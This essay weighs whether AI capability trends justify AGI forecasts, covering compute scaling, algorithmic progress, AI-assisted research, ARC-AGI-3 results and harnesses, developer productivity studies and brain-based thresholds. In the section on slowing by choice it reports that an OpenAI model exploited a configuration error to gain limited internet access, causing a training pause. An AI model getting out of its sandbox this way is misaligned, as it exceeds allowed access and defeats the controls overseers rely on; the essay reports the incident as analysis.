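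*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models improve by about 0.55 points a year. GPT-5 scored 0.56 points above GPT-4.5, about a year of progress, despite using less training compute. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose time horizon was about 15 times GPT-4's.

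People who extrapolated from GPT-3 by projecting ever larger training runs were thus wrong about what would drive progress. Progress continued anyway, so anyone who had predicted a slowdown because training runs would stop growing would also have been wrong.

Some of the extra compute moved to inference, which means running a finished model. Reasoning models often answer better when they work for longer, but a developer pays for training once, while inference costs money every time someone uses the model. Ord cites an early version of OpenAI's o3, which needed a great deal of compute to solve a puzzle he thinks an online worker would do for less than $5.

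Epoch AI expected the shift away from larger training runs to be temporary. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months. After that, it could keep growing quickly only if total training compute did too. Epoch AI therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

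This forecast looks right, though nobody outside OpenAI can confirm it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra was the company's first training run on more than 100,000 graphics processors, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning. Neither source reports how long the processors ran, which is needed to calculate the compute.

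### Ord's case for slower progress from 2027

Ord argues that each way of using more compute is running out of easy gains. In *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* (2026), he estimated that the compute used for reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before matching pre-training. It could then grow another tenfold, because GPT-4.5 had shown that companies could afford a run of that size. After that, it could grow only as fast as companies' total budgets.

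Ord also thinks that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently. A model gets a correction at every token in pre-training, but in reinforcement learning it may work for hours and then learn only whether it succeeded. He estimates that this reduces the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Reinforcement learning also works best where answers are easy to check, so scores on such tasks may overstate progress on other tasks.

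Ord expected only a bit of slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He doesn't think progress will stop, but he guesses that scaling will matter roughly half as much as it has since 2020. He also accepts that a new way of using compute could take over, as has happened before. The fast progress of 2026 is therefore compatible with his forecast, which can first be tested in 2027.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turned a similar idea into a model:

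growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

Here γ is a constant, and algorithmic efficiency measures how much a given amount of training compute can achieve. They assume that better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If all compute grows half as fast, algorithms eventually improve half as fast too, so the time horizon grows at half its old rate.

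They then used OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, in which growth slows around 2028. Under those projections, a model with a 50% time horizon of one month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon would arrive seven years later than simple extrapolation suggests. Extrapolating only from past time horizons misses this delay because it results from the projected slowdown in spending.

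To check their theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic axes, the time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line, flattening slightly at the top. They call this consistent with the theory but not decisive. Their forecast depends on total research compute, including experiments, so the jump from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with little extra training compute does not necessarily contradict the theory. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

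In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and more investment in algorithms to offset part of the slowdown.

### How fast algorithms improve

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* replies that progress would stay fast even if spending grew no faster than the economy. Algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year and hardware about 1.4 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years.

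The answer depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates differ widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the threefold estimate, which covers only pre-training. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated tenfold, counting every stage of training. The last column of this table combines each estimate with the same 1.4-fold improvement in hardware.

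| Estimate | Covers | Yearly gain | Time to tenfold effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Pre-training | 1.5-fold | 3.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | Pre-training | 2.5-fold | 1.8 years |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training | 3-fold | 1.6 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages | 3.5-fold | 1.4 years |
| Ho, February 2026 | All stages | 10-fold | 10 months |

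Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually take the improvement in models, subtract what extra compute would explain, and credit the rest to algorithms. Ho and colleagues used their combined scale and got higher estimates than earlier work. All these methods require data on how much compute each model used, and companies have published little about that since 2024.

The reply also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute grew more slowly. As the previous section explained, much of their measured progress came from inventions whose advantage increases with scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

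capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays fixed, better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability then stops at T². The real relationship is surely less strict. Researchers may also have found algorithms that suit large models because large models were what they were building, and they might find other kinds if compute became scarce.

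I think the reply is a good answer to anyone who expects progress to stop when budgets level off, but a weaker one to Ord, who predicts only a slowdown. If compute grew 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, effective compute would grow much more slowly, even if algorithms kept improving threefold a year.

### When AI does the research

AI systems could also speed up the trend by helping to improve their successors. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up even if companies add no researchers or computers. In their model, this happens when

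r × e × s > 1

- r is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort. They estimate it at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
- e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- s is the number of index points gained per proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

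The condition holds if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point must make research about 15% more productive. Algorithms then improve by about 15%, which adds roughly one more point, and the cycle repeats.

For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Even if the whole gain came from those 16 points, productivity rose by a factor of only 4^(1/16) per point, or about 9%. Reaching 15% per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold. They conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

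The inputs to this rough calculation are uncertain. The value of r comes from past data, and nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on AI systems that do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months, so figures from the previous two years may already be out of date.

An acceleration could also stall. AI systems may produce ideas faster than companies can test them experimentally. Some improvements are also limited in size. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, using the rest can only double its speed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) finds that rising research difficulty can end a period of self-amplifying progress. It also shows that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying, and that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration.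 A steep curve therefore can't settle whether progress has become self-amplifying.

Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its own progress. METR estimates a 1.9-fold acceleration in the company's benchmark scores, with an interval that includes values above and below two. Neither result isolates the contribution of AI labour, because more chips or staff could also speed up progress. If AI labour did double the rate of progress, it would roughly cancel a slowdown of the size Ord expects. But in the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI labour would speed up progress very little, because progress is limited by compute for experiments rather than by the number of researchers.

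### Slowing down by choice

Companies can also slow the trend deliberately. In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

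The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* describes a short interruption at one company. At fivefold growth a year, compute grows about 5% in 11 days, far too little to show up on a chart of AI progress. A year-long pause by every leading company would leave compute at a fifth of the level the trend predicts. Past data on compute and test scores are no guide to how likely such a pause is, because that depends on accidents, politics and how much companies trust their safeguards.

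Governments and local communities can slow progress without stopping any training. Cunningham and colleagues point out that even small obstacles to releasing models would reduce the revenue that helps pay for the next round of computers.

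## Whether better scores mean more general intelligence

Even if companies keep finding the chips, text and money, and scores keep rising, premise 4, that the measure tracks general intelligence, holds only if three other things are true. A lower loss has to bring better results on tests of ability, those results have to reflect an ability that carries over to new problems, and models have to show that ability in work that people want done.

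### People are bad at predicting text

Branwen's case for scaling relied on the link between a model's loss and its ability. If a model that predicts every text as well as a person does must understand whatever that person understands, then human-level prediction looks like a sensible threshold for AGI.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, measured how well people predict the next token. Sixty people worked through random passages of web text, guessing each token before they saw it. They were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time, and a model about the size of GPT-1 beat every participant. Practice hardly helped. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

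Training rewards a model for its whole set of probabilities, not for naming the likeliest token, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens. Instead, 54 people saw a passage with two possible next tokens, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2, and judged how likely each was to be the real one. Write r(x, y) for the probability a person gives to token x divided by the probability they give to the true token y. All the probabilities add up to 1, so

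h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y)

where h(y) is the person's probability for the true token and the sum runs over every token x. Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the sum from a sample of likely tokens. By this measure, people did worse than the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

The second result is less reliable than the first. It covers only 120 passages, participants had to choose from 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring hard to follow. Tokens that are fragments of words may also have put people at a disadvantage. The gap between people and models shrank considerably when the researchers counted only whole words in the first experiment.

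Before this, people often cited a human perplexity of about 12, so GPT-3, at 20.5, still seemed worse than humans. The estimate of 12 was itself an extrapolation. Its makers had asked people to rate how human various sentences looked. They then fitted a curve relating perplexity to these ratings for a few weak models, the best of which was a small LSTM, and extended it far past the data to the rating for human text.

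If human-level prediction means matching people's average loss, it doesn't bring human-level thought. GPT-2 probably had a lower loss than people in 2019, but it wrote less coherently than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that writing well takes only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well means giving the right probability to all the plausible ones. Prediction also rewards knowing many facts. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that a model could predict better than people because it knows more, and still be poor at planning.

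Branwen's claim was about predicting *every* text as well as a person, and the experiments don't refute that version. But a model can have a lower average loss than a person without predicting every text as well. Suppose that on 95 tokens out of 100 a model's loss is 0.1 lower than a person's, because it has learned more names and word frequencies. On the other 5, which depend on following an argument, its loss is 1.5 higher. Its total loss is 9.5 lower on the first group and 7.5 higher on the second, so its average is better than the person's even though it does far worse where reasoning matters. Comparing a projected loss of 1.24 with a human average therefore doesn't show how much a model understands.

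### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Loss falls smoothly as models grow, but some test scores stay near zero across several model sizes and then rise sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They conclude that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. If they are right, a smooth loss curve is a poor guide to what the next model can do.

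Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that emergence is a "mirage" that appears only when the scoring is all-or-nothing or otherwise uneven. For example, suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right independently with probability p gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Each token right | Whole answer right |
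|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 100% | 100% |

The left column rises in equal steps. Someone who saw only the right column would think that the first three models could hardly do the task and that the ability then appeared suddenly.

The choice of scoring method explains some jumps in performance but probably not all of them. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that, at a given difficulty, a transformer can't solve without a minimum number of layers. Changing the scoring would not enable a model with fewer layers to solve it. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), finds that smoother scoring removes some jumps while others persist. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point split into two groups,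 one that learns the task and one that doesn't.

For someone extrapolating from GPT-3, the mirage argument makes a sudden jump in a score weaker evidence of a jump in intelligence, and a score stuck near zero weaker evidence that nothing is improving. Anyone with the left column could have forecast the right one, but only if they knew beforehand that the task existed and that it required ten correct tokens in a row. Nobody had that kind of knowledge about few-shot learning before GPT-3, which was Branwen's complaint about the Penn Treebank trend line.

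### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticized the inference from test scores to general ability much earlier. He rejected the idea that a single path leads from the first programs to AI, so that even a trivial improvement is a step towards the goal. He called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Marcus makes the same point in his line about ladders.

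The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Dreyfus in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). The first fallacy she lists is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Admirers hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its question-answering system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called GPT-3 a "step toward general intelligence". Each time, people assumed that an amazing result in one area had brought the whole field that much closer to general AI. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks common sense has always been the unexpected obstacle on this supposed path.

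The objection works against anyone who assumes the continuum exists, but it doesn't show that there isn't one, and GPT-3 is a better candidate for a place on it than Deep Blue was. Deep Blue's skill at chess was no use for anything else, while GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic and answer trivia questions with the same parameters. Whether that counts as generality or as a large collection of narrow skills depends on how well the model does on tasks that nothing in its training prepared it for.

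In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, as distinct from the skills themselves. Skill alone shows little about intelligence, because a developer can train a system to almost any level of skill with enough practice data. Two people might drive equally well, one after 20 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. They would get similar scores on a driving test, but we would expect the first to pick up sailing faster.

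By this standard, a rising test score is ambiguous until we know what went into producing it, and companies rarely publish that. Naam points out in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that even the most powerful language models need far more training data than people do and struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience. They can look very efficient with few-shot prompting if we don't count the training that came before.

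### Using ideas and having them

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on the risks of advanced AI, makes the narrower objection that success on known tasks is weak evidence that a system can originate ideas. When a student solves hard exam problems, we reasonably expect some talent for research, because the two tend to go together in people. But a model may have been trained on thousands of worked solutions to similar problems, so it could pass the same exam even if it could not have invented the methods it uses. Passing is therefore much weaker evidence of research talent in a model than in a student.

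Abram Demski, another researcher in the field, replied that the distinction between using ideas and coming up with them is less sharp than this suggests. People have never drawn most of the conclusions that follow from what they already know. A model that reaches some of them by reasoning has produced something new, and developers can train the next model on the results. On this view, originality comes in degrees, and a system could become much more original by doing more of what current models already do.

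The best evidence for Demski's side has since come from mathematics. Naam notes that OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof resolving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. TheZvi's *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November 2026, says that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known unsolved problem in mathematics. It adds that Anthropic has used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. If these results hold up, they are hard to describe as success on tasks whose solutions were in the training data.

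Defenders of the objection can still point out that people had posed both of these questions long before. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes, attributes the models' progress in mathematics largely to great persistence, which lets them solve many of the easier problems. He thinks AI research is similar enough for the same thing to happen there. Unlike most fields, mathematics also offers unlimited practice with answers that a machine can check.

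AI research offers a little direct evidence. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers where the central ideas behind its recent models came from. The pre-training researchers credited people with all the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had found key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only started to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

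These are recollections from one company, and people may be reluctant to credit a program or inclined to overpraise their employer's product. This limited evidence fits Demski's view that originality develops gradually better than the view that models have none. It also fits Benson-Tilsen's warning, because the model whose ideas all came from people already scored near the top on almost every test.

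### ARC-AGI, a test built to resist memorisation

The ARC-AGI tests attempt to measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run them, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In the first two versions, a model saw a few pairs of patterns and had to work out the rule that turned the first pattern in each pair into the second. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

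The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people with no preparation solved all 135 of the test's games. It also describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.6, with hand-made software around it, scored 97.1% on a game that the software's makers knew and 0% on one they didn't. The test is meant to catch cases like this, where the skill belongs to the people who wrote the software.

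Models now score close to the maximum on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On ARC-AGI-3, the top score rose from under 1% to over 60% in six months. The best model at launch scored 0.37%, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for the next OpenAI model. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, all under the same test conditions.

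The scoring could account for some of that steepness, but most of the rise seems to come from models working out games they couldn't before. On each level, a model's score is the number of actions a good human player needed, divided by the number the model needed, and then squared. If the person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. If the model improves to 20 actions, it gets 25%, so using a fifth of the actions multiplies the score by 25. But ARC Prize found that strong models mostly don't improve this way. Once a model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

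The test conditions matter even more. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the model keeps only the notes it wrote between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed to also keep the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations instead of losing them.

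| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scores higher on the lowest effort setting with its memory intact than on the highest setting without it. A maximum-effort run also costs less with memory, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the comparison most people saw, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, took one figure from each harness. A trend line through those two scores would partly reflect a change in the test.

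OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness before Astra came out. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) showed GPT-5.6 Sol solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* puts the model's score with the new settings at 38.3%. That is nearly five times the official 7.8%, rather than the tripling in OpenAI's title, so the two figures may not come from the same set of games.

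Chollet largely accepted the complaint. He ruled out software made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, as long as companies report them along with the cost. The Adapter also seems fairer for comparing models with people, who remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. The Standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games even with that harness.

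### Two readings of the rise

ARC Prize takes the scores as evidence of much better reasoning and calls Astra a "step-function change". With the Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra also invented a compact notation to record where objects were in each game, what each control did and which moves had to come next, a record it would not have needed if it had merely memorised answers.

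A less impressive explanation for the higher scores is that developers trained their models for this kind of test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without using the real ones. Guanghan Ning ran Opus 5 on Witness, his private collection of puzzle games. It scored 43.4, statistically tied with two rivals, and its gain over Claude Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

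Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single odd game could be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning later said that Opus 5 had improved across Witness, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Both accept that the model got better at unfamiliar games, and the open question is how much of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 carries over to other tests. The Decoder notes that Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and Witness scores can't show what data the model was trained on. These results also cover only Opus 5, so they don't show how far Astra's later and larger gain carries over.

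Ning expects the skill to broaden anyway. Coding models first mastered simple, fixed tests, then frequently updated competitions, and now work as agents on real programs. Models could cover more of abstract reasoning in the same way as researchers add more unusual cases to training. If he is right, targeted training can still lead to generality, though slowly and expensively. Chollet's distinction would then matter more for how long models take to gain abilities than for what they can eventually do.

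ARC Prize says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, while much of real life has neither. The score also doesn't fully match ARC Prize's own definition, because it counts actions inside a game but ignores the model's internal computation and everything it learned before the game began. Astra learned these games with less experience of them than people needed, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much experience of other games it already had.

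Believers can fairly complain that critics set a new test whenever models master the old one, but each new version in ARC Prize's series is meant to measure the remaining gap between AI and people. The rapid rise in scores is good evidence against the claim that language models can only repeat patterns they have memorised. It is weaker evidence for premise 4, which requires scores and general ability to rise together. The results on Witness suggest that scores can rise much faster than general ability.

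### From scores to finished work

A general intelligence should be useful, so another way to check the scores is to look at what people produce with the models. Software is the best place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves a public record.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. For developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output rose by these factors:

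| Stage of work | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes sent for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Gains are smaller on measures closer to something a user could install. In four large app stores, the number of new apps grew, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. A growing share of new apps had almost no users.

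Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by weak links. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and release it, and those people haven't sped up nearly as much. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and human effort at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with a single stage shows how tight this limit is. If code X and human effort H count equally, output is

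Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With human effort held at 1, increasing the code from 1 to 2 raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The study compares developers who chose to adopt AI with others who hadn't, so the two groups may differ in other ways, though careful matching should remove much of that problem. It can measure quality only indirectly, and it misses software that companies write for their own use. Releases may also come some time after the code is written.

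Taken at face value, the result counts against expecting output to rise as steeply as model capabilities. It doesn't show that the models failed to become more intelligent. Even a brilliant new employee won't raise a company's output by much if their work waits three weeks for approval. The study also roughly indicates how far the tools were from AGI, because a system that could do the whole job would also handle the review and planning, which would remove the bottleneck.

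OpenAI's internal data provide a more direct test of the models themselves. In September 2026 the company reported how often its agents succeeded at tasks set by its researchers. Naam calculated that between January and July the agents reached 80% success without human help only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. METR's results imply that the 80% time horizon doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's benchmark scores suggested 80% success on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long.

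In November OpenAI published newer figures, and Google released similar ones. Naam's later essay, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after a correction for vague or impossible requests, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from benchmarks gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long.

Naam admits that the comparison isn't like for like. The biggest difference, which probably explains a lot of the gap, is that METR times skilled people who are new to the problem, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates of task length assume such an expert, a 33-fold gap shrinks to about threefold. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic marking, while a researcher's request may leave half of the problem unstated.

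The choice of an 80% success rate also affects the size of the gap. OpenAI's October success rates were 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If success falls steadily with the logarithm of task length, these rates imply a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, about eight times the 80% horizon. The ratio is only about five on METR's tasks, so the benchmark estimate behind Naam's 33-fold gap would be about 44 hours at 50% success, and the gap would be about 20-fold. That is still large, but the comparison suggests that the agents' main weakness on real work is unreliability, since they fail at a surprising number of short tasks even though they complete a surprising number of long ones.

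Agents are much better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI reports that they succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Infobae notes that the company also warned that some of the improvement since March may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. OpenAI also reports that a person stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks at which agents succeeded in the first half of the year.

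Researchers still find the agents valuable. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 preferred working with OpenAI's latest model to working with a mid-career human engineer who had a model from 2024. According to Noahpinion, METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, though the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that higher spending explains much of it. If METR is right, unreliable agents can still do a lot of useful work when experts direct them. But METR measured that acceleration with Anthropic's own index of model capability. A faster rise in the index shows that AI is helping to build models with better scores. Treating that rise as evidence of growing general intelligence would assume premise 4 instead of testing it.

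## Where on the scale AGI would lie

Even if the first four premises hold, the trend gives a date for AGI only if AGI lies at a known point on the scale (premise 5). Forecasters have tried to find this point by measuring the human brain, asking when a model's writing would pass for a person's, and choosing a task length.

### Moravec and the price of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec used the brain to estimate where AGI would lie. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he argued that AI tends to improve as fast as the hardware available to researchers. If so, a forecaster needs to estimate only the brain's computing speed and the future price of computing.

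Moravec's *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) explains how he estimated the brain's speed. A computer needs about a billion operations a second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does. He scaled this up by the number of neurons to get 10 trillion operations a second for the whole brain. In *Mind Children* (1988), he projected that a computer this fast would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

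Moravec's hardware forecast was largely accurate. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that cost about $6 million and passed 10 trillion operations a second. Branwen's *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026) calls the forecast for the $1,000 computer "remarkably accurate". But growth was less regular than Moravec's chart showed, according to Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026), which summarises a New York magazine profile of him.

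Sources disagree about when Moravec expected human-level AI. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) contains an imaginary conversation in which Moravec forecasts it for about 2010, while Infobae gives 2028 and Branwen gives roughly 2040. Part of the confusion is over whether one powerful enough supercomputer would be sufficient or ordinary researchers would need such a computer on their desks. On the same hardware trend, the first reading gives a forecast of about 2010, which failed, and the second gives about 2030, which cannot be judged yet.

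The brain's speed is also a doubtful threshold, because a computer can be that fast without having learned anything. A machine doing 10 trillion operations a second would need about 1,000 years to train GPT-3. Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. He also expected engineers to design an AI's abilities by hand, and thought at the time that neural networks were a dead end.

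His estimate of the brain's speed rose from 1 trillion operations a second in the 1970s to 100 trillion by the late 1990s. Exponential growth makes such errors have less effect on the predicted date. In 1974 he found that the price of a transistor fell a hundredfold every decade, and at that rate a hundredfold error moves the date by ten years. That is tolerable in a forecast made 40 years ahead, but not in one that puts AGI five years away.

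### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated how much computation the brain does and how much training a neural network of similar power would need with 2020 algorithms. She then projected how soon bigger budgets, cheaper chips and better algorithms would make such training affordable. Her forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

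Nobody knew how much training such a network would need, so Cotra averaged several guesses, which she called "anchors", weighting them by plausibility. One anchor was all the computation that animal brains have done during evolution. Others depended on how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, note that her combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude of compute.

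Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, blames the assumed growth rate rather than the wide range. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but newer data from Epoch AI show that it grew 10.7-fold. Crossing 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and less than 12 at the second.

Most of the error was in algorithms, which Cotra expected to become 30% more efficient each year. The newer estimate is 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition showing that the compute needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She lowered that figure, reasoning that researchers can make faster progress on a narrow benchmark than toward transformative AI. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

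Alexander, who wrote the retrospective, thinks the choice of anchor mattered little because the extreme guesses roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network that plans hours to days ahead, barely changes the date. With growth of 10.7-fold a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the threshold moves the date by only about a year, but the full 20 orders would still take 19 years to cross.

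None of this confirms that the threshold is right, because AGI hasn't arrived. John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later model of the same type and got AGI in 2030. Alexander notes that this fits what people in the field now expect, but many of them rely on the same trends, so their expectations are not an independent check.

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific doubt about the threshold, raised by David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of the retrospective. Cotra had estimated that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. She based this on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and other such pairs. Schneider-Joseph pointed out that most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer 20 years earlier or later. Even at Cotra's slow rate of 30% a year,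 algorithms improve about 190-fold in 20 years, so the same answer can't be right for both 2000 and 2020.

### How long a model can pass for human

Barnett and Besiroglu, both then at Epoch AI, wanted a threshold that experiments could refine. Their method, the Direct Approach, is based on how much text a judge would have to read to tell a model's writing from a person's. They argue that if an expert can't tell a model's scientific papers from real ones after reading them in full, the model must be at least as competent as the people who write such papers.

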